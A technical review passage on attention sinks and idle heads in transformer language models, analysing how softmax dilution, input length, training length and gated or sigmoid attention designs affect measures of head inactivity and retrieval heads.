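The simplest way to lengthen an input is to let it continue. Because of the causal mask, this changes nothing that the model has already computed. (Models that rescale their scores according to the total length of the input are an exception.)

A head therefore cannot become active at a position where it was idle. If it seems to wake up as the text grows, it is behaving differently at later positions, and a score for the whole text registers this only gradually. If $f(i)$ is the head's first-token weight or output norm at position $i$, the score of a text with $T$ tokens is

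$$S(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} f(i), \qquad S(T+1) - S(T) = \frac{f(T+1) - S(T)}{T+1}.$$

This is a running average, and each new position moves it less than the one before. If a head has an average first-token weight of 0.8 over 500 tokens and then ignores the first token completely at token 501, its average falls by only 0.0016. The scores at two lengths, $T_1$ and $T_2$, give the average over the added positions alone:

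$$\frac{T_2\,S(T_2) - T_1\,S(T_1)}{T_2 - T_1}.$$

A head that scores 0.8 over the first 100 tokens and 0.5 over the first 400 averages 0.4 over tokens 101 to 400. The whole-text score of 0.5 therefore makes the head look more idle than it is over those later tokens.

Relative output norm is a ratio of two running averages. It equals a weighted average of the head's relative norm at each position, with more weight on positions where the whole layer produces large outputs. It does not measure changes that affect all heads in a layer equally. For example, if every head in a layer doubled its output after token 1,000, no head's relative norm at any position would change.

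The text itself also differs at later positions. If a program follows 500 tokens of prose, the head in Llama-2-7B that responds to code will become active because of the program rather than the length of the input.

Another experiment is to keep the last 100 tokens fixed, put either 50 or 5,000 tokens before them, and measure attention from those last 100. With the longer prefix, they have more to attend to, and their attention weights can change in every layer. This comes closer to testing whether more context activates a head, because the measured tokens stay the same.

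### How the softmax dilutes attention

Length can change a head's attention even if the head does not respond to anything in the text. Wang and colleagues describe this as attention dilution, in which the weight on any single token "inevitably decreases" as the context grows. That is only true if the attention scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose the highest and lowest scores at a query position differ by at most $\Delta$. With $n$ tokens, a token gets the largest possible weight if it has the highest score and the other $n-1$ all have the lowest:

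$$a \;\le\; \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\Delta}}{n}.$$

The second step holds because $e^{\Delta}$ is at least 1. Models of this kind normalize each token's vector before computing queries and keys, so scores are bounded and every head has a finite $\Delta$. But because the bound grows exponentially with $\Delta$, a moderately larger range can postpone dilution to much longer contexts. The bound $e^{\Delta}/n$ falls below 1 at about 400 tokens if $\Delta$ is 6, and only at about 163,000 tokens if $\Delta$ is 12.

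The next table describes a head that, at every position, gives the first token a score of 6 and every other token a score of 0. The first token's value vector is zero. The last two columns show the head's output at the last token under different assumptions about the other value vectors.

| Other tokens | Last token's weight on the sink | Average weight on the sink over the whole text | Output norm if the values are unrelated vectors of length 1 | Output as a share of the values' common mean |
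|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.016 | 0.88 |

The head applies the same rule throughout, but as the input grows, the last token goes from attending mostly to the sink to attending mostly to the text. Its weight on the sink drops below 0.3 once there are about 940 other tokens. The average sink weight over the whole text falls more slowly, dropping below 0.3 only at about 2,800.

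Whether the head's output grows depends on the value vectors. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. The sum of $M$ such vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{M}$, so the output has a length of about $\sqrt{M}/(e^6 + M)$. This never exceeds 0.025, even though the head gives the text far more attention as the input grows.

If the value vectors have a nonzero mean, their shared component does not cancel, and the output approaches that mean as the text grows. Suppose each vector has length 1 and their mean has length 0.3. The output norm then rises about sixfold, from about 0.04 with 64 other tokens to 0.26 with 3,000. But the head adds nearly the same vector at every late position, so its output contains almost no information about any particular token. Although output norms identify idle heads better than first-token weight does on a given input, a rising output norm can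 result from dilution.

The sink keeps its share of the attention only if its score rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, each time the number of other tokens doubles. With 3,000 other tokens, the head in the table would need a sink score of 9.85 instead of 6 to give the sink 0.86 of its attention.

### Three texts of growing length

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested how the number of inactive heads changes as a text grows. They scored the 1,024 heads of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct at increasing lengths of three educational web pages, each at least 512 tokens long: a literary commentary, a popular science article and an article about software licensing. A head counted as inactive if its first-token weight was above 0.077 or, in a separate count, if its relative output norm was below 0.457. They had chosen each threshold so that 15% of heads counted as inactive on MMLU.

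The share of inactive heads measured by first-token weight declined as the texts grew. The share measured by relative output norm was noisy at first and then converged. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that inactivity clearly depends on context.

The decline measured by first-token weight is weak evidence for this, because it would happen even if no head changed its behaviour. The first token always attends to itself with a weight of 1, so, as Gu and colleagues note, a head's average first-token weight over $T$ tokens is at least $1/T$. For 12 tokens this minimum is 0.083, above the threshold of 0.077, so every head counts as inactive on texts of up to 12 tokens. A head that attends equally to all available tokens counts as inactive on texts of up to 60 tokens.

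The threshold also comes from much longer inputs. The MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and tend to be about 3,000 tokens long, so a threshold that selects 15% of heads there should select many more on a short text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expected the decline because a longer text gives each query more tokens to attend to, and because OLMo-2 models use other sinks besides the first token. A head that moves its attention from the first token to a later sink has a lower first-token weight but is just as idle.

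The convergence measured by relative output norm could come entirely from averaging. If a head's relative norm varies randomly from token to token around a fixed level, the random variation in its average over $T$ tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, making it about 5.7 times smaller at 512 tokens than at 16. If neighbouring tokens tend to have similar norms, the variation is larger at both lengths but still shrinks by roughly the same factor.

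This affects how many heads fall below the threshold. For example, a head's relative norm might average 0.6 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 0.6 from token to token. If the variation is roughly normal, the head's average falls below 0.457 in about 23% of ten-token texts and almost never in 500-token texts. As texts got longer, the head would stop counting as inactive even though it had not changed. Other heads, with a long-run average just below the threshold, would count as inactive more often.

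The points on the curve are also not independent, because the average over 500 tokens includes all the tokens in the average over 400. The share of inactive heads would therefore level off even if individual heads kept switching on and off at the same rate throughout the text.

The noise at short lengths may be more informative. If the heads varied independently, their fluctuations would mostly cancel across 1,024 heads, and a share of around 15% would typically vary by only about one percentage point. Larger swings would mean that many heads respond to the same tokens, as the active-dormant account allows.

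A clearer test would score separate stretches of the text, such as tokens 1 to 64 and 65 to 128, instead of everything up to a given point. Finding fewer inactive heads in the later stretches would show that heads are more active later in the text. The test would also have to cover longer inputs, since 512 tokens is only about a sixth of a typical MMLU prompt in the same study.

### Fewer sink heads but strong sinks

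Gu and colleagues measured the share of sink heads at different lengths, averaging over 100 texts. The share tends to fall as texts get longer, and the fall is clearer at stricter thresholds.

Dilution would produce both results. In the worked example, the head's average weight on the first token drops below 0.5 at about 1,000 tokens, 0.4 at about 1,600, 0.3 at about 2,800 and 0.2 at about 5,400, so a strict threshold excludes the head at a much shorter length than a lenient one. If a model has many heads with different sink scores, the number above a strict threshold will start to fall at shorter lengths than the number above a lenient one, even though no head has changed how it scores tokens.

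Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between two kinds of input in Qwen2.5-7B. A small fraction of heads had a first-token weight above 0.8 on web pages cut to random lengths of up to 3,000 tokens, but almost none did on MMLU prompts. The researchers suggest length as one explanation. The content also differs, because an MMLU prompt repeats the same question format several times, which gives copying heads more repeated patterns to copy.

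Xiao and colleagues found that attention sinks remain strong in long texts. They ran Llama-2-7B on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first. In most layers it was often more than half, and only the two lowest layers were clear exceptions. Because they measured only the last token's attention, early tokens, which have few others to attend to, cannot have raised the figure.

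These findings are compatible. If a head's score for the first token is about 8.3 higher than its scores for the other tokens, and those are all equal, the first token receives 98% of the attention at position 64 and half at position 4,096. Although its share falls by almost half, it averages 0.69 over all 4,096 positions, so Gu and colleagues would still count the head as a sink head at their usual threshold of 0.3. With the same scores, the average would drop below that threshold only at about 28,000 tokens. Heads that fall below it at shorter lengths have weaker sinks.

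The result does not show that most heads in Llama-2-7B are idle at the end of a long text. Half the attention is well short of the 90% that Oskin required to count a head as abstaining, and the other half may produce a substantial output. The figures are also averages over the heads in each layer, so they can hide heads that barely attend to the sink.

Tokens other than the first may also act as sinks. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-7B to a memory of 4,096 tokens and ran it on a much longer text. Its perplexity was 11.88 when the memory always included the first token and 9.59 when it always included the first four. The model evidently relies on several initial tokens, so a measure that counts only attention to the first probably misses some of the attention that goes to sinks.

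### Twenty documents instead of one

Neither study shows what a head does with additional text when the model needs to use it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, where they added text before the tokens they measured. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a question with either one document that contained the answer, or that document and 19 irrelevant ones, and measured where each head attended as the model wrote its answer.

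They selected the heads that gave the relevant document the most attention in the 20-document case and called them contextual heads. The table shows the top five. Its last column is a prediction calculated from their figures, which assumes that the irrelevant documents take attention from everything else in equal proportion.

| Layer and head | Weight on the sink with one document | Weight on the sink with 20 documents | Weight on the 19 irrelevant documents | Predicted weight on the sink with 20 documents |
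|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 23 | 0.187 | 0.105 | 0.516 | 0.091 |
| 12, 1 | 0.153 | 0.079 | 0.568 | 0.066 |
| 15, 18 | 0.317 | 0.254 | 0.423 | 0.183 |
| 15, 22 | 0.280 | 0.244 | 0.391 | 0.171 |
| 14, 2 | 0.458 | 0.294 | 0.339 | 0.303 |

All five heads give the sink less attention when there are more documents. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a long context "activates" more attention than a short one, and suggest using the weight on the sink as an indicator of this.

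If the irrelevant documents take 51.6% of a head's attention and no other score changes, everything else keeps 48.4% of its previous weight. The sink kept more than that in four of the five heads and about that much in the fifth, so competition from the additional documents is enough to explain the drop in its weight. The relevant document lost more than predicted in all five heads. In head 23 of layer 13, its weight fell from 0.555 to 0.209, below the predicted 0.269. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many questions and the model's answers may differ between the two cases.

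However, the heads spread their attention unevenly over the irrelevant documents. In head 23, an average irrelevant document received 0.027, but the one that received the most on each question got 0.160 on average, compared with 0.209 for the relevant document. The head therefore responds to content, and some irrelevant documents presumably look like good matches for the question.

Zhu and colleagues also looked separately at questions the model could answer from the relevant document alone. When the model still answered correctly with 20 documents, head 23 gave the relevant document 0.290 of its attention and the strongest irrelevant one 0.125. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 0.106 and 0.202. The weight on the sink was similar, at 0.114 and 0.093 respectively. A low weight on the sink therefore indicates that a head is attending to the documents, but not whether it is attending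 to the relevant one.

The model's accuracy depends on how much attention these heads give to the relevant document. With 20 documents, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. When Zhu and colleagues increased the attention that the top 20 contextual heads gave to the relevant document, accuracy rose to as much as 91.6%, higher than the 84.7% the model achieved with that document alone. When they removed almost all of that attention, accuracy fell to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% the model achieved with only irrelevant documents.

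In another experiment, training small adjustments to the queries and keys of these heads made them attend more to relevant text, even without labels showing which document was relevant. The additional attention came mainly from the sink, and accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. Before this training, then, the heads put attention on the sink that could have gone to useful text in the 20 documents, so a head's attention to the sink does not prove that the input contains nothing useful to it.

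These results concern a small and unusual group of heads, since only 37 of the model's 672 heads gave the relevant document more than 10% of their attention. All five heads in the table already gave the sink less than half of their attention when there was only one document. The experiment therefore shows that already active heads redistribute their attention as the input grows, but it doesn't show that inactive heads become active.

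### Heads that stay concentrated

If all heads had fixed attention scores like those in the worked example, each would spread its attention over more tokens as the input grew. The example head's effective number of tokens rises from 1.3 to 5 to 70 at the three lengths in the table. Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to Llama-3-8B. One of their two heads behaves somewhat like the example head, with an effective number that reaches a few hundred, but the other stays between 1 and 2 at every length.

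An effective number of 2 or less means that a single token gets at least half the attention. In an input of 8,000 tokens, this requires a difference of at least 9 between the highest and lowest scores. The second head must have either a very large difference at all lengths or one that grows with the input. Its attention may still become somewhat diluted, since the top token's weight could fall from 0.99 to 0.71 while the effective number stays between 1 and 2.

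Wang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of head need different treatment. A head that retrieves one fact has to keep its effective number low as the input grows, while a head that gathers information from the whole text has to let it rise. They therefore give each head its own multiplier for its attention scores, which can increase with the length of the input in proportion to

$$\left[\ln\left(1 + \frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]^{\gamma},$$

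where $L$ is the input length, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length that $L$ must exceed for the multiplier to grow, and $\gamma$ is learned separately for each head. In models they trained this way, $\gamma$ averaged about 0.1 after the first layers. With that value, making the input eight times as long as the reference length raises all scores by about 12%. A score difference of 9 would grow by 1.1, which is about half of the 2.1 needed to prevent dilution completely.

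Dilution can also disappear altogether if a model replaces the softmax. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*, use a function called entmax, which can make attention weights exactly zero. In the version they trained, the weight of a token with score $s_j$ is

$$a_j = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}s_j - \tau\right]_+^2 ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. For the worked example, with a score of 6 for the sink and 0 for the rest, $\tau$ is 2. The sink gets a weight of exactly 1 and the other tokens get exactly 0, whether there are 64 of them or 3,000.

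Gonçalves and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model of this type on 64 texts, at lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They divided each head's attention weights into 64-by-64 blocks and measured block sparsity, the share of blocks that contained only zeros. Half of the heads have a built-in penalty that lowers the scores of distant tokens, and these heads were sparse at every length. The other heads, which have no information about position, were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparser as the texts grew, especially in the middle and later layers. Average sparsity rose with every increase in length.

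This is compatible with the finding that a head in Llama-3-8B attends to more tokens in longer inputs, because a head can attend to a smaller share of the text and still attend to more tokens. For example, a query that gives weight to half of 4,096 tokens attends to 2,048, while one that gives weight to a fifth of 32,768 tokens attends to about 6,550.

Sparsity can also rise without any change in what a head does. A head that always attends to the latest 512 tokens would leave about 77% of the available attention weights at zero in a text of 4,096 tokens, and about 97% in a text of 32,768. Neither sparsity nor low entropy shows whether a head attends to the right word or to a sink.

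Removing dilution did not always help with long inputs. On RULER tasks with about 32,000 tokens, the entmax model scored 39.4 on average, compared with 36.8 for a softmax model that handled position the same way. When both models instead used the rotation of queries and keys standard in Llama models, entmax scored 23.4 and softmax scored 27.3.

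## How training length and attention design affect inactivity

In the entmax model of Gonçalves and colleagues, attention became sparser as texts grew longer, so a head's response to length depends partly on the formula that turns scores into weights. Heads may also idle because of this formula or the training data, rather than because of the individual heads themselves. Researchers can separate these causes by training models from scratch, changing one factor at a time and counting the attention sinks that form.

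### Training without short contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained seven-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text. A model normally learns from its prediction at every position in a training sequence, including the first few, where it has almost no context. In some runs, Sun and colleagues excluded early positions from the training loss, so the model learned only from predictions made with at least about 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of context.

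They then ran each model on 64-token inputs. They counted a head as a sink head if any token in the first half of the input received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average.

| Positions included in the loss | Share of sink heads | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
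| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 | 30,634 |

When the loss included short contexts, the share of sink heads stayed between 42% and 46%, whatever the maximum length. Without short contexts, it fell to between 1.2% and 13.0%. The runs that ended at 5,120 and 6,144 tokens had about as many predictions per sequence as the standard run, so a lack of training signal can't explain the drop.

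Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are largely a by-product of learning to predict from short contexts. The sink heads in their models mostly attend to tokens near the query, and the researchers argue that the sink lets these heads ignore distant text. A sink head may therefore be processing nearby text rather than sitting idle. It is less clear why heads would no longer need the sink in long contexts, which contain more distant text to ignore.

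The method of counting sinks suggests another explanation. Four of the models were never trained on predictions made with only 64 tokens of context. Attention at such early positions affected their training only indirectly, through later tokens that attended to those positions. A head in these models could therefore use a sink when processing the token at position 3,000 but behave differently at position 50.

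The last column of the table suggests that some sinks survive at later positions. In ordinary models, a few very large entries in the first token's vector give it nearly the same key on every input, so heads can easily single it out. In three of the four models trained without short contexts, the largest entry was 8 to 11 times its standard size, so these models probably still mark some tokens as special. But this is weak evidence, because large entries and sinks can occur separately. In another run, an extra normalization step reduced the largest entry to 520 but left the share of sink heads at 44.7%.

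### Longer sequences in smaller models

According to the over-mixing argument, models need more sinks when they train on longer sequences. Barbero and colleagues tested this on models with about 120 million parameters, training each on five billion tokens. Models trained only on 128-token sequences developed almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common as training sequences got longer, then levelled off. All the models reached similar validation losses.

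This is consistent with the drop that Sun and colleagues found. Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum length but always included short contexts in the loss, whereas Sun and colleagues saw the drop when they excluded short contexts.

The studies differ on the effect of maximum length alone, which was large in the small models and slight in the large ones. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues started at 256 tokens, where the effect may already have levelled off. Their models also had far more training, and sinks accumulate as training continues. Doubling the training from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 63.3%, a much bigger change than increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens produced.

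The explanations are harder to reconcile than the results. If sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, models trained only on long contexts should have the most, but they had the fewest. Counting these models' sinks at positions beyond 1,024 would test both explanations more fairly.

Sinks also depend on how developers assemble training sequences. Developers usually fill each sequence by joining several documents. In a separate experiment with 2,048-token sequences, Barbero and colleagues found that 65% of heads had a sink on the first token when tokens could attend to earlier documents in the sequence, but only 28% did when tokens could attend only to their own document. The restriction shortens the available context, so the lower share fits their result on context length. But adding a start marker to each document raised the share to 83%, with the same validation loss of 2.67. A high share of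 sink heads may therefore reflect the formatting of the training data as much as the amount of work the heads do.

### Sparser attention at every test length

Longer training sequences also make attention more concentrated. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same amount of computation for each. They measured sparsity, the share of attention weights below a small threshold such as 0.001 or 0.0001.

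Models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention with lower entropy at every test length (512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens). At 512 tokens, only the model trained on 256-token sequences was tested beyond its training length, so unfamiliar lengths can't explain the trend among the other models.

As in the entmax model, sparser attention does not mean more idle heads, because the few tokens that keep their weight may be either sinks or relevant words. The result of Muhtar and colleagues could therefore come from more sinks, which Barbero and colleagues found, or from more precise retrieval.

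Another of their measurements suggests that the sparser models made better use of their layers. They replaced one layer at a time with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The share of useful layers increased from 0.69 in the model trained on 256 tokens to 0.81 in those trained on 2,048 and 4,096. It fell to 0.75 at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity was also worse. Because this test replaces attention and MLP together, it cannot show whether individual heads did more.

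### Retrieval heads during long-context training

Wu and colleagues found that a model's retrieval heads mostly keep their role when developers extend it to longer texts. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model, on another 200 billion tokens to extend its context from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They calculated retrieval scores at six checkpoints during this training.

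Of the 30 heads with the highest scores at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29 of the 30 stayed the same. Two randomly chosen sets of 30 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about one head.

These overlaps compare neighbouring checkpoints, so small changes could add up. Even so, at most 13 of the original top 30 retrieval heads can have left the top 30 over the whole period, so at least 17 remained at the end.

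The heads that qualified as retrieval heads at the start copied more on average as training continued, and more heads passed the score threshold of 0.1. A head that rises from 0.09 to 0.11 becomes a retrieval head by this definition without changing much, so the number of retrieval heads grew partly because existing heads got better at copying. Liang and colleagues conclude that the original training largely determines which heads retrieve, and that the later training strengthens them.

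The additional training also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant text. Liang and colleagues kept the amount of text after the needle constant and added more before it. Before long-context training, the added text made the model less certain of the correct answer, but after training it had little effect at most distances. They did not measure the heads in this test, so stronger retrieval heads are only a plausible explanation.

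Tokui and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 0.6 billion parameters, which they trained first on 4,096-token sequences and then on sequences of about 262,000 tokens. They compared heads of different widths (the number of entries in each query, key and value) and averaged the counts over three runs.

| Head width | Retrieval heads before long training | Retrieval heads after | Heads in both lists |
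|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Nearly all the original retrieval heads remained retrieval heads after long training. The models with the narrowest heads gained three more on average, which raised the share of retrieval heads among heads with access to the whole text from 4.2% to 7.3%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Tokui and colleagues rescaled the attention scores when they tested the models before long training, but not afterwards.

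When the long training was repeated with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen, attention on texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens still became more concentrated, though less than when these matrices could change. The frozen heads must have behaved differently because the rest of the model sent them different vectors or rescaled their inputs. A head's own matrices therefore do not fully determine how widely it spreads its attention, and they may not fully determine when it is inactive either.

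### Designs that let a head attend to nothing

A softmax head has to hand out a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant. Sigmoid attention removes this requirement by calculating each weight separately:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}.$$

In sigmoid attention without rescaling the weights to sum to 1, a head can give every token a weight near zero. If every token scores −12, each weight is about 0.000006 and the head adds almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found that attention sinks did not emerge in models of up to one billion parameters that used this kind of attention.

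With sigmoid attention, an idle head can still add more noise as the text gets longer. If irrelevant tokens each have a score of −5, their total weight is 0.43 for 64 tokens and 20 for 3,000. If their value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, the length of the head's output grows from about 0.05 to 0.37. To keep the total weight constant, the scores have to fall by about 0.69 each time the number of tokens doubles.

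A learned sink score keeps the softmax but adds a term to its denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

For each head $h$, the model learns a number $b_h$ that acts as the score of an imaginary token whose value vector is zero, so the head no longer needs a real token as its sink. Softmax dilution affects this imaginary token as much as it would a first token with a fixed score.

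Softmax-off-by-one, one of the softmax alternatives that Sun and colleagues list, adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to fixing $b_h$ at zero. If 1,000 real tokens also score zero, the imaginary token gets only about a thousandth of the weight, so the head can idle only by giving all the real tokens very low scores. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, it still relied on the first few tokens as sinks.

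Gated attention leaves the weights alone and shrinks the head's output instead:

$$\tilde{o}_i = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each entry of the output by the matching entry of the gate. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

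*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results on this design, which Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) summarize in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, but only to 30.1% when all heads shared one gate value. After being extended beyond its training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the model without gates.

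Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gating in their own models, which have only about one million parameters. However, when they changed the training objective and kept the architecture the same, almost all of the sink disappeared. Results from models this small may not hold in large ones, but this one also suggests that the softmax does not produce sinks by itself.

### What the gates reveal about idling

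Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in their larger models. Without a gate, 46.0% of heads were sink heads. A gate that depended on the token's current vector reduced this to 4.5% when it had a separate value for each entry of the output, and to 6.4% when it had one value per head. With a single value for all heads, 31.2% were still sink heads. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2.

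Sinks remained common, at between 41.3% and 44.3%, when gates learned a fixed value and applied it to every input. If the same heads were idle on every input, fixed gates could have switched them off permanently and made their sinks unnecessary. The remaining sinks suggest that heads need to switch on and off depending on the input, as the active-dormant account holds.

A gate that depended only on the query position still left 41.1% of heads as sink heads, and one that depended only on the token's identity left 31.1%. These results are the best evidence so far that when a head should idle depends on context. The evidence is indirect, because a model might keep using sinks that already work well even if a fixed or positional gate could replace them.

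Sinks also require sufficiently wide heads. When Sun and colleagues widened the heads from 8 to 128 entries, the share of sink heads rose from 4.1% to 46.0%. They attribute this to wider heads having more room to separate the sink's key from other keys. A narrow head may therefore be unable to form a strong sink, even if the softmax creates a need for one.

### Idle heads without a first-token sink

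With these designs, the attention weight on the first token is not a reliable sign of inactivity. The next table shows four heads at a query position with 1,000 tokens to attend to, none of them relevant. All value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, except the sink's in the first row, which is zero.

| Design | How the head idles | First-token weight | Total weight on all tokens | Length of the final output |
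|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a sink | First token scores 12, the rest 0 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Sigmoid | All tokens score −12 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Learned sink score | Sink score is 12, all tokens score 0 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Softmax with a gate | All tokens score 0, gate is 0.006 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0002 |

All four heads contribute equally little, but only the ordinary softmax head has a high first-token weight. The drop in first-token weight from 46.7% to 4.8% that Qiu and colleagues found therefore does not mean that heads became more active, since they may be inactive just as often with their gates closed.

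Output norms still indicate inactivity if researchers measure them after any gate. The head in the last row has an output of length 0.03 before its gate, more than 160 times the length of its final contribution. For a head with a learned sink score, the share of the softmax that goes to the extra term (0.994 in this example) can replace first-token weight as an indicator.

Some newer models have few layers where first-token weight can be measured. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with a context window of one million tokens, replace softmax attention with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads. The other 24 use gated attention. The model's developers report benchmark scores at a million tokens but no sink measurements, and Qiu and colleagues tested only up to 128,000 tokens. We therefore don't know how often heads are inactive in a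 gated model at the longest advertised context lengths.

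## Whether findings from short prompts hold on realistic inputs

Much of the detailed evidence about individual heads comes from prompts of a few dozen tokens, which are short enough for a researcher to inspect every attention weight. But people use language models on contracts, code and long conversations, where these findings may not hold. The threshold for counting a head as inactive may need to change, analysis of the longer input may identify different heads, or a head may do something other than what the short prompt suggested.

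### Thresholds that depend on the dataset

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the thresholds at which 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct count as inactive on each of three question sets.

| Dataset | What each prompt contains | Threshold for first-token weight | Threshold for relative output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | The question alone | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | Five worked examples and the question | 0.109 | 0.473 |
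| MMLU | Five worked examples and the question, about 3,000 tokens | 0.077 | 0.457 |

The first-token weight threshold that classifies 15% of heads as inactive is 3.4 times as high on PIQA (0.265) as on MMLU (0.077), while the equivalent thresholds for relative output norm differ by less than 9%. Using the MMLU first-token threshold on PIQA would classify more than 15% of heads as inactive, and using the PIQA threshold on MMLU would classify fewer, but neither result would mean that the heads had changed what they do.

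Softmax dilution would produce this order of thresholds, since PIQA prompts are probably the shortest and MMLU prompts the longest. But the datasets also differ in subject, question format and number of worked examples, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in thresholds comes from length.

The same problem affects the comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, where some heads gave the first token a weight above 0.8 on web pages from FineWeb-Edu but almost none did on MMLU. The web pages had random lengths of up to 3,000 tokens. If those lengths were evenly spread, about one page in six had fewer than 500 tokens, and these short pages could account for the high weights. Cutting the same pages at 50, 500 and 3,000 tokens would separate the effect of length from that of the dataset much better.

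The choice of measure also affects where the inactive heads seem to be. Measured by first-token weight, they are mostly in later layers on MMLU, including more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many are in early layers, including more than half of the heads in layer 3. Measured by relative output norm, each layer's share of inactive heads is similar across all three datasets.

Some of this stability comes from dividing by the layer average, which prevents a whole layer from looking idle. Similar shares also don't mean the same heads look idle. Relative output norm is still the safer measure to use across datasets, but a list of heads found with it needs checking on the new data.

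### Finding retrieval heads at different lengths

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* gives more direct evidence on whether a list of heads carries over. The study looks for heads that attend from a question to the documents that help answer it. If $q$ is the set of tokens in the question and $D^{*}$ the set of tokens in the relevant documents, a head's score is

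$$\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^{*}} a_{ij} ,$$

averaged over many questions. If the four tokens of a question give the relevant document 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 of their attention, the head scores 0.25. Unlike the copying score of Wu and colleagues, this one also credits a head that finds a passage by its meaning.

The question-based score and the copying score select quite different heads. The researchers scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Only eight of the top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score, although chance would give about one. Masking the top 32 heads by the question-based score made the model fail the needle-in-a-haystack test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though the copying score comes from that test.

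To test whether the heads work at other lengths, the study chose 16 heads using inputs of one length, then used their attention to rank documents by relevance in inputs of that length and another. The table compares them with a method that uses the attention of all heads. "Search" covers web questions and factual claims, and is scored by how high the relevant documents rank. "Chat" is the share of relevant messages in LongMemEval that the method ranks near the top. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The longer inputs have 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 64,000 for Qwen2.5-7B.

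| Model and task | Length of test inputs | All heads | Heads found at 32,000 tokens | Heads found at the longer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, search | 32,000 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search | 128,000 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 32,000 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 128,000 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 32,000 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
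| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 64,000 | 17.4 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 32,000 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 64,000 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 77.0 |

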